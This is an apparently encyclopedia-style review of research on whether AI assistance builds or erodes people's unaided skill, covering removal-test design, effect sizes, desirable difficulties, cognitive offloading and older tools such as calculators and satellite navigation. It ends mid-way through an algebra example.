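# Evidence on whether AI assistance builds or erodes independent human skill

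## Independent skill and how it is tested

After an AI system helps a person with a task, that person may be better at doing it alone, worse, or about the same. Research on which of these happens, and when, has grown quickly since chatbots such as ChatGPT entered schools and workplaces in late 2022. It also draws on older psychology experiments on how practice produces memory and skill, and on older studies of pilots and doctors who work alongside automation. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), an economic model of reliance on AI, calls the competence that still functions without AI support "cognitive capital".

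How much AI's effect on independent skill matters depends on how likely people are to have to work without AI. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) argues that doctors lose a skill only where they no longer need to use it, so the practical concern is how likely the technology is to fail, how long the failure would last and what would happen in the meantime. The extreme case is a guardian AI, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people that protects humanity from catastrophe and on which people may come to depend. If it broke down, people would have only their own abilities to deal with the threats it had been holding off. Nobody can run that experiment, so the nearest evidence comes from studies of ordinary learners using ordinary chatbots.

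### What to measure

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task while AI help is available. Unaided performance, the measure of independent skill, is how well they do it without AI or other outside help. Most experiments test unaided performance within minutes of practice because that is easier. Retention is unaided performance after a delay of days, weeks or longer. Transfer is unaided performance on problems that differ, to varying degrees, from those practised. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) presents a framework for testing people who check claims with AI. In this framework, transfer is near when the new claims resemble the practised ones in subject and kind of evidence, and far when the same checking strategy has to work in a different subject.

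An invented example shows why these are worth keeping apart. Ana and Ben practise algebra on the same 20 problems, Ana with a chatbot and Ben alone. Both then take three more 20-problem tests without help.

| | Ana (practised with AI) | Ben (practised alone) |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | 18 | 12 |
| Similar problems, minutes later | 10 | 13 |
| Similar problems, three weeks later | 7 | 11 |
| Different problems, three weeks later | 4 | 8 |

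A teacher who saw only the practice sheets would put Ana well ahead. On every later test Ben leads.

People who do better than others with AI help can do worse than them without it. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Siyan, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had beginners finish a game of Othello with a chatbot and then play two new endgames without it. The board has 64 squares, so more than 32 discs wins. One player finished the assisted game with 41 discs and averaged 26 alone, while another finished with 19 and averaged 36 alone. These two were extreme cases picked for close study, but across the sample, players with higher assisted scores also tended to have lower unaided scores (a correlation of about −0.31 among 97 players). Every player had the chatbot, so the correlation can't show whether having it made anyone worse, but it does show that assisted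 scores were a poor guide to how well people could play alone.

Assisted scores can also give a biased estimate of independent skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) used people's speed on logic puzzles in a phase when many had help to predict their speed when working alone. The prediction was too high by an average of 0.22 correctly placed objects a minute for people who had asked for help, and too low by 0.15 for those who had not.

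Researchers often treat scores achieved with AI assistance as evidence of learning. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) criticise a meta-analysis (a pooled statistical summary) of 69 studies, which was meant to measure how ChatGPT and similar tools affect student learning. The meta-analysis reported a large gain in academic performance, but they think this probably reflected success at the immediate task rather than learning.

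An unaided test straight after practice is better evidence, but it does not show that a skill lasts. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment, some of the gains remained after the AI was removed. The paper calls this "carry over" and avoids the word "learning". The follow-up was immediate and did not test people on a new task that drew on the same skills. Tests of retention and transfer can also give different results. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of eye-tracking studies, reports that search with generative AI increased what users retained but did not improve transfer.

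### Less skill, lost skill, and skill never acquired

A person can come to do badly without AI in three ways, and people often call all three "losing skills".

People who use AI may gain less skill than they would have gained without it. The puzzle experiment is a clear example. Wu and colleagues tested 124 adults before, during and after a 20-minute phase in which two of three groups could buy hints with points, at either a low or a high price. The "AI" was a button that revealed the correct position of one object. Unaided speed rose in all three groups, by 1.95 correct objects a minute with no AI, 1.66 with high-price hints and 1.32 with low-price hints. The evidence for a difference between the no-AI and low-price groups is weak, since it was significant only in a one-sided test at the 10% level. Even if the difference is real, the low-price group still improved at the puzzles, so it would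 be wrong to call the result deskilling.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person already had. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on training doctors, attributes it to disuse. Each act of delegation may be reasonable, but together they wear the skill away. Deskilling is the easiest of these harms to notice, because the person does worse on assessments they once passed. In principle it is also the easiest to treat, by bringing back the practice that the AI displaced.

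Another case is the person who never acquires the skill because the AI was always there. Such a trainee has no earlier score to fall from, so routine monitoring has no decline to detect, and there is no former practice to bring back. The effect adds up across generations. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* notes that a whole profession may lose a skill once nobody remembers how to perform the task. This could happen without any younger member losing a skill they once had. For dependence on a guardian AI, which might last longer than a human life, this case seems the most relevant of the three.

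### The removal test

The standard way to find out whether AI assistance builds or erodes independent skill is a removal test, which compares people who practised with AI to people who practised without it, after the AI is taken away. In the simplest version, a researcher randomly assigns people to two groups and gives both the same material to practise, but lets only one group use AI. Both groups then take the same test without it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a difference in test scores too large to be due to chance comes from how they practised.

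Small choices in the set-up, such as what participants are told and who is excluded, can shift the result. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment on fraction arithmetic, people with access to a chatbot were told in advance that the test would measure what they could do without it. That gave them a reason to do some of the work themselves, and the same chatbot might harm skill more among people who expect always to have it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. Weak participants with a chatbot could reach that threshold by submitting its answers, so the control group, which had no chatbot, lost more of its weakest members. This may have inflated the gap between the groups, as the paper acknowledges.

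A more basic mistake is to read the drop at the moment of removal as the harm. Trattner separates two quantities that this mistake runs together:

- effect of past practice = average unaided score after practising with AI − average unaided score after the comparison activity
- current tool advantage = average score with the tool − average score without it, among people with the same practice behind them

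Someone who scores 90 with a chatbot and 70 without it has a current tool advantage of 20 points. This gap measures how useful the chatbot is, but it doesn't show whether the person's own skill has changed. They may have started at 40 without the chatbot and learned a great deal.

The measured effect of practising with AI can depend heavily on the comparison group, as Trattner's hypothetical numbers show. Suppose people later judge claims with 70% accuracy after practising with AI, 70% after practising alone and 60% after no further practice. The effect of practising with AI is then zero compared with practising alone, but +10 percentage points compared with no further practice.

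Studies usually compare AI users with a no-AI control, a group that practises the same material without AI. This comparison shows what the students would have learned without the chatbot, which is what a school would want to know. It cannot show that anyone lost a skill, because a group that scores below its control may have improved, stayed the same or got worse. Only a test before practice began can distinguish these outcomes.

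Comparing people's scores with their own earlier scores can show loss of skill, which makes it the natural choice for studying trained professionals. Its weakness is that other things change between the two tests. The best-known example is a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews along with the objections to it. After hospitals introduced an AI aid, experienced doctors working without it found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. Critics replied that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that the study covered only 19 doctors. The two tests must also be equally hard, or a change in score may reflect only the difference in difficulty. The comparison can also miss harm, because people usually improve with repetition. In the puzzle experiment, the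 cheap-hint group looks unharmed when compared with its own earlier score, and only the comparison with the no-AI control group shows the shortfall. To detect both kinds of harm, a study needs a test before practice and a control group.

Some trials compare AI with a human teacher. In *Effects of Generative AI–Supported Virtual Reality Dental Skill Training on Learning Performance*, dental students who trained with ChatGPT did better on tests of operative skill than students who received traditional guidance from an instructor. That result can help a dental school choose between the two, but it doesn't show whether either is better than practising alone. Students could learn more from an AI than from a mediocre teacher and still learn less than they would have through hard independent work.

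When researchers cannot randomise, they look for naturally occurring comparisons. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) follows millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that are easier to hand to a chatbot with those that are harder, and supervised work with unsupervised work. The study covers a far longer period than any laboratory session, but it assumes that nothing else caused these kinds of work to diverge in the same years.

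### Reading the size of an effect

Tests differ in length and difficulty, so researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SD). They divide the difference between the groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. If the AI group averages 55, the control group averages 60, and the standard deviation is 10, the effect is −0.5 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the control group then scores higher than about 69% of the AI group. An effect of 0.1 SD would be hard to notice in a classroom.

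In the Othello study, players who had used the chatbot held 0.25 more discs per game on the unaided boards than players who had never had it, a standardized effect of 0.08 that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Those who had stated their own reasoning in at least 40% of their messages held 1.78 more discs than the players without AI, an effect of 0.59. Nobody assigned them to do this, so they may have been better players to begin with. Both results imply a spread of about three discs.

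Effect sizes measured in standard deviations (SD) can mislead in two ways. The SD depends on who sits the test, so the same five-mark gain is a larger effect in a class of similar students than in a mixed one. The effect size also doesn't show whether people had help when they earned the scores. The meta-analysis that Yan and colleagues criticise found a gain of 0.7 SD, which would be remarkable for unaided skill but much less so for students with ChatGPT open.

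Percentage changes also need care because they can be relative or in percentage points. The fall in adenoma detection from 28.4% to 22.4% is 6 percentage points, or 21% of the starting rate. A reader who takes the 21% for percentage points will think the decline more than three times as large as it was. Drops from 10% to 8% and from 50% to 40% are both relative falls of 20%, but they mean very different things for the people concerned. The much-quoted 17% fall in exam scores in a Turkish school mathematics trial is also relative; *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) gives it as 0.054 on a normalised score.

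### Surveys and brain recordings

Much of the public argument rests on surveys of AI users and recordings of their brain activity, neither of which tests what a person can do alone.

*PAUSE* (2026) summarises a study by Gerlich of 666 people, in which those who used AI tools more tended to score lower on critical thinking. A correlation at one point in time cannot show whether AI weakens critical thinking or whether people who find such thinking hard use AI more often. Self-reports can also mislead. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an experiment in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported increased cognitive engagement but did worse on tests than a control group that studied by traditional methods.

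The brain study that drew the most attention is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, by Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025). They had 54 people write essays over three sessions using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool, and recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG). The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, meaning the statistical coupling between signals at different points on the head. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) estimate that a design of this kind needs about 159 participants. They add that lower connectivity may reflect shifts of attention, a change of strategy or lower motivation. *The extended hollowed mind*, an essay that otherwise raises concerns about AI, acknowledges that reduced activity of one kind during chatbot use could reflect greater efficiency or less effort.

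Kosmyna and colleagues took ChatGPT away from its users once, in a fourth session that 18 people returned for. The people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and those who had written without a tool used ChatGPT. The session therefore had no group that had practised without a tool and wrote without one again, which a removal test needs for comparison.

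## Why effortful practice produces lasting skill

Long before chatbots, psychologists found that how well people do during practice can be a poor guide to how much they learn from it. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews the experiments behind this finding. It defines performance as what a researcher can observe during practice or right after it, and learning as the lasting change that supports retention and transfer.

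Learning can happen without any visible change in performance. In 1930 Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group found food at the end every day, one never did, and one found it only from day 11. Before day 11, the third group made as many errors as the rats that never found food. Once the food appeared, its errors dropped to about the level of the rats that had always had it, which showed that these rats had been learning the maze while their behaviour seemed aimless.

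People can also improve quickly during practice and keep little of the improvement. Robert Bjork, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, coined the term "desirable difficulty" in 1994 for a condition that worsens performance during practice but improves later retention or transfer.

### Storage strength and retrieval strength

Robert and Elizabeth Bjork explain such cases with a theory they published in 1992, in which every memory or skill has two strengths. Storage strength is how well the person has learned it, meaning how thoroughly it connects with other things they know. Retrieval strength is how easily they can call it up now, given the cues around them. A hotel guest's room number has high retrieval strength during the stay but little storage strength. In *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (2011), the Bjorks assume that current performance depends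 entirely on retrieval strength, so a person can do well today on something they will soon be unable to do.

Bjork and Bjork (2020), in *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice*, say that what was new in their theory was its account of how the two strengths interact:

- The higher the storage strength, the more retrieval strength rises when the person studies or recalls the material.
- The higher the retrieval strength at the moment of practice, the less storage strength rises.

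The second rule is less intuitive, and it explains why easy practice teaches little. Suppose a student reads the solution to an equation and immediately solves another of the same kind. She gets the answer right because the method is fresh in her mind, but her storage strength barely changes. If she waits three days and half forgets the method, solving the same equation takes more effort and increases her storage strength more. Some forgetting between sessions therefore helps, as long as she can still recall the method.

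Researchers can't observe storage strength directly, so they infer it from how slowly people forget something and how quickly they relearn it. The theory also assumes that people never lose storage strength, only access to what they have stored, which would be hard to prove. Some older results are hard to reconcile with the Bjorks' statement that further practice produces little or no learning when a skill is maximally accessible. In a 1929 experiment by Krueger, for example, people who could already recall a whole word list and then studied it for as many trials again remembered more of it up to 28 days later than people who stopped there. This result is compatible with the weaker claim that such practice adds less than practice after some forgetting.

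### Recalling instead of rereading

*Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006) provides the clearest demonstration that an immediate test can favour the worse method. In the first experiment, 120 undergraduates read two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. They then reread one passage for seven minutes and spent another seven writing down what they could remember of the other, with no feedback. Students tested five minutes later recalled 81% of the ideas in the passage they had reread and 75% of those in the passage they had tried to recall. Recall practice was ahead by 68% to 54% among students tested after two days, and by 56% to 42% among those tested after a week.

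The second experiment gave 180 students four periods with a single passage and varied how they used them.

| Use of the four periods | Ideas recalled after 5 minutes | Ideas recalled after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Read in all four | 83% | 40% |
| Read in three, recalled in one | 78% | 56% |
| Read in one, recalled in three | 71% | 61% |

Students who only read the passage got through it about 14 times, while those who recalled it three times read it about 3 times. The reading group scored 1.22 SD higher after five minutes, but the recall group scored 1.26 SD higher after a week. One recall period produced most of the benefit, and the further gain from three was small enough to be due to chance.

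Students who had only read the passage gave the most confident predictions of how well they would remember it in a week, 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.0 for those who had recalled it three times. The first group's confidence matched how they would have done five minutes later.

Participants recalled the same passages in the same way on the final test as on the practice tests, so these experiments show retention but don't test whether learning transfers to new tasks. They still matter for interpreting trials of AI, few of which include a delayed test. If working from a chatbot's answers resembles rereading, an immediate test may understate how much skill people miss out on.

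### Spacing and mixing practice

Learning usually lasts longer when people spread the same amount of study over time. In an experiment by Bloom and Shuell that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, high-school students learned French vocabulary either in one 30-minute session or in 10 minutes on each of three consecutive days. The two groups scored virtually the same on a test straight after their last session, but a week later the students who had spread out their study remembered more.

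Spacing out practice often makes progress feel slow. When Baddeley and Longman trained British postal workers to type new postcodes, those with shorter daily practice needed more days to reach any given level but retained the skill better. They were also less satisfied with their training, because they could see that they were behind the others. In a later survey of undergraduates, 93% judged cramming more effective than spaced study. Hundreds of experiments have found the opposite, which makes the benefit of spacing one of the best-supported results in memory research.

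Interleaving means mixing different kinds of problems together instead of finishing one kind before starting the next. Rohrer and Taylor (2007) taught people to find the volumes of four unusual solids. One group did four problems on each solid before moving to the next, while the other did the problems in mixed order. The first group solved more problems during practice, but Bjork and Bjork report that a week later the mixed group solved 63% of new problems and the first group solved 20%.

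One likely reason is that mixed practice makes students choose a formula for each problem, as a test does, while students working through a block of cone problems already know which one to use. The Bjorks also suggest that mixing may lead people to notice how the problems differ, and that it makes them recall each method after working on something else. Mixed practice also spaces out the problems of each kind, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of interleaving from that of spacing. Researchers have since found some evidence that interleaving adds a benefit of its own.

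The benefit of interleaving can depend on the test. Shea and Morgan (1979) had people learn three sequences for knocking down small barriers, with 18 attempts at each. Ten days later, people who had practised one sequence at a time did very badly on a test that mixed the sequences. On a test that took one sequence at a time, they did almost as well as people who had mixed the sequences in practice. Someone who practises in a predictable setting may therefore look competent until the setting changes. The same could be true of someone who has always had a chatbot to identify the kind of problem, though these experiments did not test that.

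### Producing an answer before seeing it

People remember an answer better if they produce it themselves than if they read it. Experiments on this generation effect often use a word-pair design that goes back to Slamecka and Graf (1978). Participants read some pairs in full, such as "long" and "short", and complete others themselves, such as "hot" and a blank for its opposite. Later they see the first word of each pair and try to recall the second. They recall more of the words they produced, a result researchers have replicated hundreds of times.

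Bjork and Bjork concluded, before chatbots, that learners lose a powerful opportunity to learn whenever they look up or are told something they could have worked out. Answer offloading, which means asking an AI for the complete solution to the problem one is meant to practise, removes that opportunity by definition. Learners don't lose this opportunity when they look up a fact they had no way of deriving.

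Even a wrong guess can help people remember the correct answer. In experiments by Kornell, Hays and Bjork (2009), people saw a word such as "whale" and guessed its partner before learning that it was "mammal". The pairs were so loosely related that nearly everyone guessed wrong, but they still remembered these pairs better than pairs they had only read. One explanation is that guessing brings related ideas to mind and people then link the correct answer to them, though researchers dispute this.

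Productive failure is a teaching method that applies the same idea to whole problems. Students try problems they have not yet learned to solve before the teacher explains how to solve them. The word-pair experiments support this method indirectly at best, because a guess takes seconds and the correct answer follows at once, whereas a student may spend half an hour on a hard mathematics problem and finish discouraged. Bjork and Bjork accept that an unsuccessful attempt can make later study more effective, provided the learner knows enough to recall something relevant.

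### Guidance and feedback

Teachers of physical skills often move the learner's body through the right motion. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a 1968 study by Baker in which people practised following a moving target with a joystick, some while another person physically guided their movements. The guided group did better during training and on tests soon afterwards. Six weeks later, the unguided group did better, and the guided group remembered no more than people who had only watched. Similarly, in a 2002 study of cricket bowlers, a harness that corrected their technique helped in the short term but gave no lasting benefit over practice without it.

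Many researchers have extended this argument from guidance to feedback. According to the guidance hypothesis, feedback after every attempt improves performance during practice but worsens it once the feedback stops, because learners come to rely on it. *Meta-analysis of the reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning* notes that textbooks present this as a fundamental principle. If it also held for mental work, it would be a serious reason to worry about AI tutors that correct every step.

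The pooled evidence does not support the guidance hypothesis. One meta-analysis found no significant effect of giving less feedback, whether people were tested during practice or later, but the experiments were generally too small to detect a modest effect. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, which was preregistered, compared immediate tests with delayed ones. The guidance hypothesis predicts that the effect of less feedback changes between the two, but the analysis detected no significant change. The two analyses cover the same field and probably share many experiments, so they are not independent confirmations.

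An earlier review by Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) did not confirm that the reversal occurs generally. It appeared only with particular laboratory tasks and extensive practice, and when people were learning to adjust a feature of a movement, such as its force or timing. *Autonomy support and reduced feedback frequency have trivial effects on learning* reports a golf-putting experiment in which giving feedback less often made almost no difference.

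The motor-learning research gives little reason to expect that feedback alone makes people dependent, though constant feedback may still do some harm that small studies missed. Marschall and colleagues found that learners did not need feedback after every attempt, which suggests that teachers can give less of it without much harm to learning.

Guidance and feedback may have different effects because of when they come. Guidance does part of the movement for the learner, whereas feedback arrives after the learner has made the whole attempt. By analogy, an AI that comments on a finished attempt should pose less risk to skill than one that supplies the next step. The joystick and putting experiments cannot confirm this for algebra or writing.

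### When difficulty stops helping

Bjork and Bjork stress that a difficulty helps only if it sets off mental processes that support learning and the learner has the background to respond to it successfully. Without that background, the difficulty becomes undesirable. Many difficulties slow people down and teach them nothing, such as a chemistry lecture in a language the student doesn't understand.

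This qualification could make the idea seem circular. If a difficulty counts as desirable only after learners do well on a delayed test, teachers can't use the label to plan lessons. Hodges and Lohse, whose article the Bjorks discuss, propose criteria that a teacher could apply in advance. The difficulty should be relevant to the task, different from what the learner is already doing, and something the learner can potentially overcome. The last criterion depends on the learner as well as the exercise, so an exercise that helps one student can be useless for another.

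Beginners often learn more from worked examples, problems with the solution written out step by step, than from trying to solve problems without guidance. *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma* cites several reviews of this research and explains that worked examples reduce the demands on cognitive resources. A beginner facing an equation may use up all their attention searching for something to try, while an example lets them focus on the method. But someone who already knows the method could have solved the problem alone, so reading the example takes the place of useful practice. Researchers call this change the expertise reversal effect.

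A simple calculation shows why the better choice can change as skill grows. Let p be the probability that a student solves a problem without help. Then:

expected gain from trying = p × gain from success + (1 − p) × gain from failure

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student gains 10 units of learning from solving a problem, 1 from trying and failing, and 4 from studying a worked example. A beginner with a 10% chance of success gains 1.9 units on average by trying and would learn more from the example. A more advanced student with an 80% chance gains 8.2 on average by trying. Trying is the better choice when the chance of success is above one in three.

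Advocates of productive failure and of worked examples disagree about the value of a failed attempt in this calculation. If a failed attempt followed by an explanation is worth 5 units, more than the explanation alone, even a student who is certain to fail should try first. If failure only uses up time and patience, a beginner should start with the worked example. The answer probably depends on the subject and on how long the student is left to struggle.

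The reversal may not appear in practice. *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma* compared materials that gave more and less help and, unexpectedly, did not find that their benefits differed between students with high and low prior knowledge.

Showing people the solution can also fail with beginners. VanLehn et al. (2007) describe a study by Wood and Middleton in which young children learned to assemble a puzzle with a tutor. Three tutors relied almost entirely on demonstrating the whole assembly and then asking the child to repeat it, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". Children learned most from tutors who adjusted their prompts to give just enough information for the next move. Worked examples may be more effective than these demonstrations because a student can study a written solution line by line, while a child who watches someone assemble a whole puzzle has to remember all of it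 at once.

### The assistance dilemma

Koedinger and Aleven, who study computer tutors for subjects such as mathematics, call the choice between giving and withholding help the assistance dilemma. Students who get too much help don't do the recalling and problem-solving they would have learned from, while those who get too little get stuck or practise mistakes. Teachers have argued about this for generations, some favouring direct instruction and drill, others discovery and student initiative. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* argues that neither side will turn out to be right in general, and that researchers need to identify the ways help can vary and find the best level of each for a given goal and the student's current knowledge.

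The timing of help matters as well as the amount. A worked solution can replace a student's attempt if it comes first, or correct the attempt if it comes afterwards. A tutor might start a new topic with full examples, withdraw them as the student improves, and bring back some help when the problems change. Each of these decisions depends on what the student can do at that moment.

Any AI tutor has to work out how much help to give, and what it sees during a lesson can mislead it. It mostly sees work that students do with its help, which is a poor guide to what they can do alone. More correct answers after a hint are also weak evidence that the hint taught anything, because the methods that improve performance fastest during practice are often the ones that lead to the least retention. A tutor that adjusted its help to maximise correct answers within the lesson would tend to give too much.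 To find the right level, it would need to test students without help, then test them again the same way after they have had time to forget.

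## What happens when a tool does the mental work

A student who asks a chatbot for a solution is doing what psychologists call cognitive offloading, which people have long done with notebooks, calendars and calculators. In *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), a review of the research, Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert define it as the use of physical action to reduce the mental work a task requires. Examples include tilting the head to read a sideways sign instead of rotating the image mentally, and setting a phone alarm instead of keeping an appointment in mind.

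A teacher wouldn't worry about either habit, but would worry if a person handed over work that would have taught them something. It therefore helps to know what makes people offload work and what they lose or gain by it.

### Why people hand work over

Setting up a reminder or typing a question takes some effort, so people have to judge whether it is worth it. Gilbert and colleagues (2020) built an experiment in which they could calculate the right answer. Participants dragged numbered circles out of a box on a screen while remembering that certain circles had to leave by a particular side. They could rely on memory and earn 10 points for each circle they remembered, or set reminders and earn fewer points. For either choice:

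expected points per circle = chance of getting it right × points offered

Someone who remembers 55% of the circles can expect to earn an average of 5.5 points per circle from memory. If reminders make them fully accurate, they should refuse reminders when each circle would earn 5 points and accept them when each would earn 6. People in these experiments chose reminders more often than would have maximized their points.

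One reason is that people underrate their own memory. Boldt and Gilbert (2019), in *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, gave a version of the circle task to 363 people online. On average, participants predicted that they would get 75% of the special circles right, but they got 85%. They first did the task from memory, then repeated it with the option of setting reminders by moving the special circles next to the correct side. The experimenters explained this trick to one group and left the other to discover it. In both groups, people who had been less confident at the start set more reminders, even after the analysis controlled for how well they had actually remembered. The standardised coefficients were −0.21 in the group told about the trick and −0.38 in the group left to discover it.

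That is still a correlation, but Gilbert and colleagues also changed people's confidence directly. They gave some participants easier practice, and they told some that their performance was excellent while telling others who had done equally well that they could improve. People whose confidence rose set fewer reminders, although their memory was no better than before.

Other evidence is less clear. *Individual Differences in Prospective and Retrospective Memory Offloading* (2024) reports that people who underestimated their memory did not offload more often, whether they had to remember to do something or recall information, so confidence may matter more in some tasks than others. People can also offload sensibly. In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading* (Hu, Luo and Fleming, 2019), participants who could save some word pairs on a computer before a memory test saved the hardest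 ones.

Low confidence can't fully explain why people use too many reminders, because participants still did so after easy practice and praise had made them overconfident. People also overuse reminders because they dislike mental effort. Sachdeva and Gilbert (2020) found that paying people for good performance reduced the excess use of reminders but did not eliminate it. If people had only misjudged their memory, the money should have made no difference.

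Habit also affects whether people rely on a tool. Scarampi and Gilbert (2020) made some people use reminders and others rely on memory, then let everyone choose. Both groups tended to stay with the method they had started with. Using reminders did not worsen people's unaided memory, at least in the short term, but it made them less willing to rely on it. PsyBlog's *What The Internet Is Doing To Human Memory* describes a similar experiment with trivia. After answering hard questions with Google, 30% of participants did not try to answer any of a later set of easy questions from memory. A student used to a chatbot might likewise stop attempting problems they could still solve.

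### What people forget and what they gain

People usually remember less of the information they offload to a tool. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, asked 172 students to copy arrangements of 12 pictures on a tablet. The original and the copy were never visible at the same time, so students could either memorise several pictures at once or keep looking back. Looking back is a form of offloading because the screen stores the arrangement. For half the students, the original took two seconds to appear each time, which made looking back slower.

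Students who could look back instantly did so 3.6 times per arrangement, compared with 2.3 times for those who had to wait. They also finished in 49 seconds rather than 55, not counting the waiting time. On a later surprise memory test, the students with instant access put 5.9 of the 12 pictures in the right place and the others 7.1, a difference of about 0.4 SD. Waiting might have helped by giving people time to rehearse, but in an unplanned analysis, the researchers attributed most of the benefit to looking back less.

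A second experiment, with 172 new students and eight pictures per arrangement, varied whether students knew that a memory test was coming.

| Pictures placed correctly, out of 8 | Did not know about the test | Knew about the test |
|---|---|---|
| Instant access to the original | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Two-second wait | 5.2 | 6.3 |

Students who expected a test looked back less and remembered about one more picture than those who didn't. Easy access still harmed their memory about as much as it did the other students'. In a third experiment, Grinschgl and colleagues forced some students to look back as much as possible. Those who knew about the test could almost completely make up for the harm to their memory. People can therefore offload heavily and still learn, but only if they are trying to learn.

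Offloading can also help people learn something else. *Digital amnesia* (Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman, 2026) describes an experiment by Storm and Stone in which people who saved a word list to a computer remembered that list less well but the next one better. One explanation is that the saved words no longer interfered with the new ones. The benefit depended on people trusting the computer to keep the file. Runge and colleagues found that saving a list also helped people with mental arithmetic right afterwards. The arithmetic benefit may be brief, since Geissler and colleagues found it in the first five problems but not across all 15.

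Fabrizio and colleagues then looked for the same benefits in the everyday habit of taking screenshots. In seven experiments with 892 students in total, they found clear drawbacks and no consistent benefit. In one experiment, students viewed 44 artworks on their phones and took screenshots of half. They later recognised 78% of the works they had only viewed and 70% of those they had captured. They were also worse at remembering which works they had captured. Using screenshots efficiently as a record would require the opposite, because a saved image is useful only to someone who remembers saving it.

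In another experiment, 129 students did a minute of mental arithmetic after either viewing a set of artworks or taking screenshots of them. Those who took screenshots solved 10.4 problems on average and those who only viewed the art solved 11.6, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The only sign that taking screenshots helped was slightly better recall of a second set of artworks, and this appeared only under particular conditions and with lenient marking.

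The screenshot results need not contradict the word-list results. In the word-list experiments, people were trying to memorise the words, so saving a list meant they no longer had to hold it in mind. Most of the screenshot experiments did not require memorising anything, so there may have been no mental effort for a screenshot to save. If that is right, offloading frees capacity only when people would otherwise have done the work themselves, and this helps them learn only if they then use the capacity for learning.

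### Search engines, calculators and satellite navigation

Plato objected to writing because people would come to depend on it, and later tools have prompted the same fear. Three of those tools have been in use long enough for researchers to look for damage.

Sparrow and colleagues (2011) reported that when people expect to be able to look information up, they remember it less well but remember better where to find it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites their paper only as history, not as evidence, because parts of it have repeatedly failed to replicate. One failure came in the Social Sciences Replication Project, which tested the paper's separate claim that hard questions make people think of computers, so the result leaves the claim about memory open. Grinschgl and colleagues describe a word-list experiment that gives the memory claim some support. Two groups studied the same words in the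 same way, but one expected to have the list available later, and that group remembered fewer words.

People may lose little by forgetting a fact they can look up, but they can't look up a skill, such as judging an argument or solving an unfamiliar equation, when they need it. The search-engine research is therefore only indirect evidence about how chatbots might affect skill.

Research on calculators is closer to the question, because calculators carry out steps that students are supposed to learn. Hembree and Dessart (1986) pooled 79 classroom studies and Ellington (2003) pooled 54. Both found that using calculators improved students' skills in carrying out mathematical operations and solving problems. But students who have a calculator during a test have an advantage, so tests without calculators are a better measure of independent skill. Ellington found that results on those tests were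 mixed, but that calculator use had not hindered students' skill development.

Hembree and Dessart found an exception in the fourth grade, when American children are nine or ten. Sustained calculator use at that age appeared to hold back the basic skills of average students. The review found no such harm among younger children, even though they too are still learning to do by hand much of what a calculator does, so that may not explain the harm in fourth grade. Students in these studies used calculators alongside ordinary mathematics teaching, so the results don't show what would happen to students who learned with a calculator and little else.

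Satellite navigation gives more reason for concern, but the evidence is thinner. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers and found that those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. This correlation can't show which came first, since people who get lost easily have more reason to use GPS. Retesting the same people can show whether heavy use comes before a decline. Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and those who had used GPS more since the first test had declined more steeply. But the sample was very small, and the drivers decided for themselves how much to use GPS, so something else may have caused both the heavier use and the decline.

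A much larger body of evidence links technology use to better cognitive health in old age, but it doesn't show whether technology weakens particular skills. Benge and Scullin (2025) pooled 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults and found that those who used digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. Older people whose minds are already failing may give up computers, which would produce the same pattern. Impairment is also a much broader outcome than the loss of a particular skill, since someone who relies on a phone for directions can score well on a dementia test and still be unable to find their way across town without the phone.

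### Offloading around a skill and offloading the skill itself

These results make more sense when we consider which part of a task the tool takes over. A calculator does the arithmetic in a physics problem, but the student still has to work out the physics. A navigation system that announces every turn does nearly all the navigating for the driver.

*Designing Against Deskilling* distinguishes two effects of offloading mental work to chatbots. Offloading can free attention by removing work that is not central to what the person is trying to learn, but it undermines learning when it removes the work the task is meant to teach. The Network for Quality Digital Education's *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education* (2026) calls these beneficial and detrimental offloading.

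Suppose a teacher sets this problem to a class learning to turn a description into equations. A theatre sells 230 tickets for £2,620, with adult tickets at £14 and child tickets at £8. How many of each did it sell? If *a* is the number of adult tickets and *c* the number of child tickets, then:

a + c = 230

14a + 8c = 2,620

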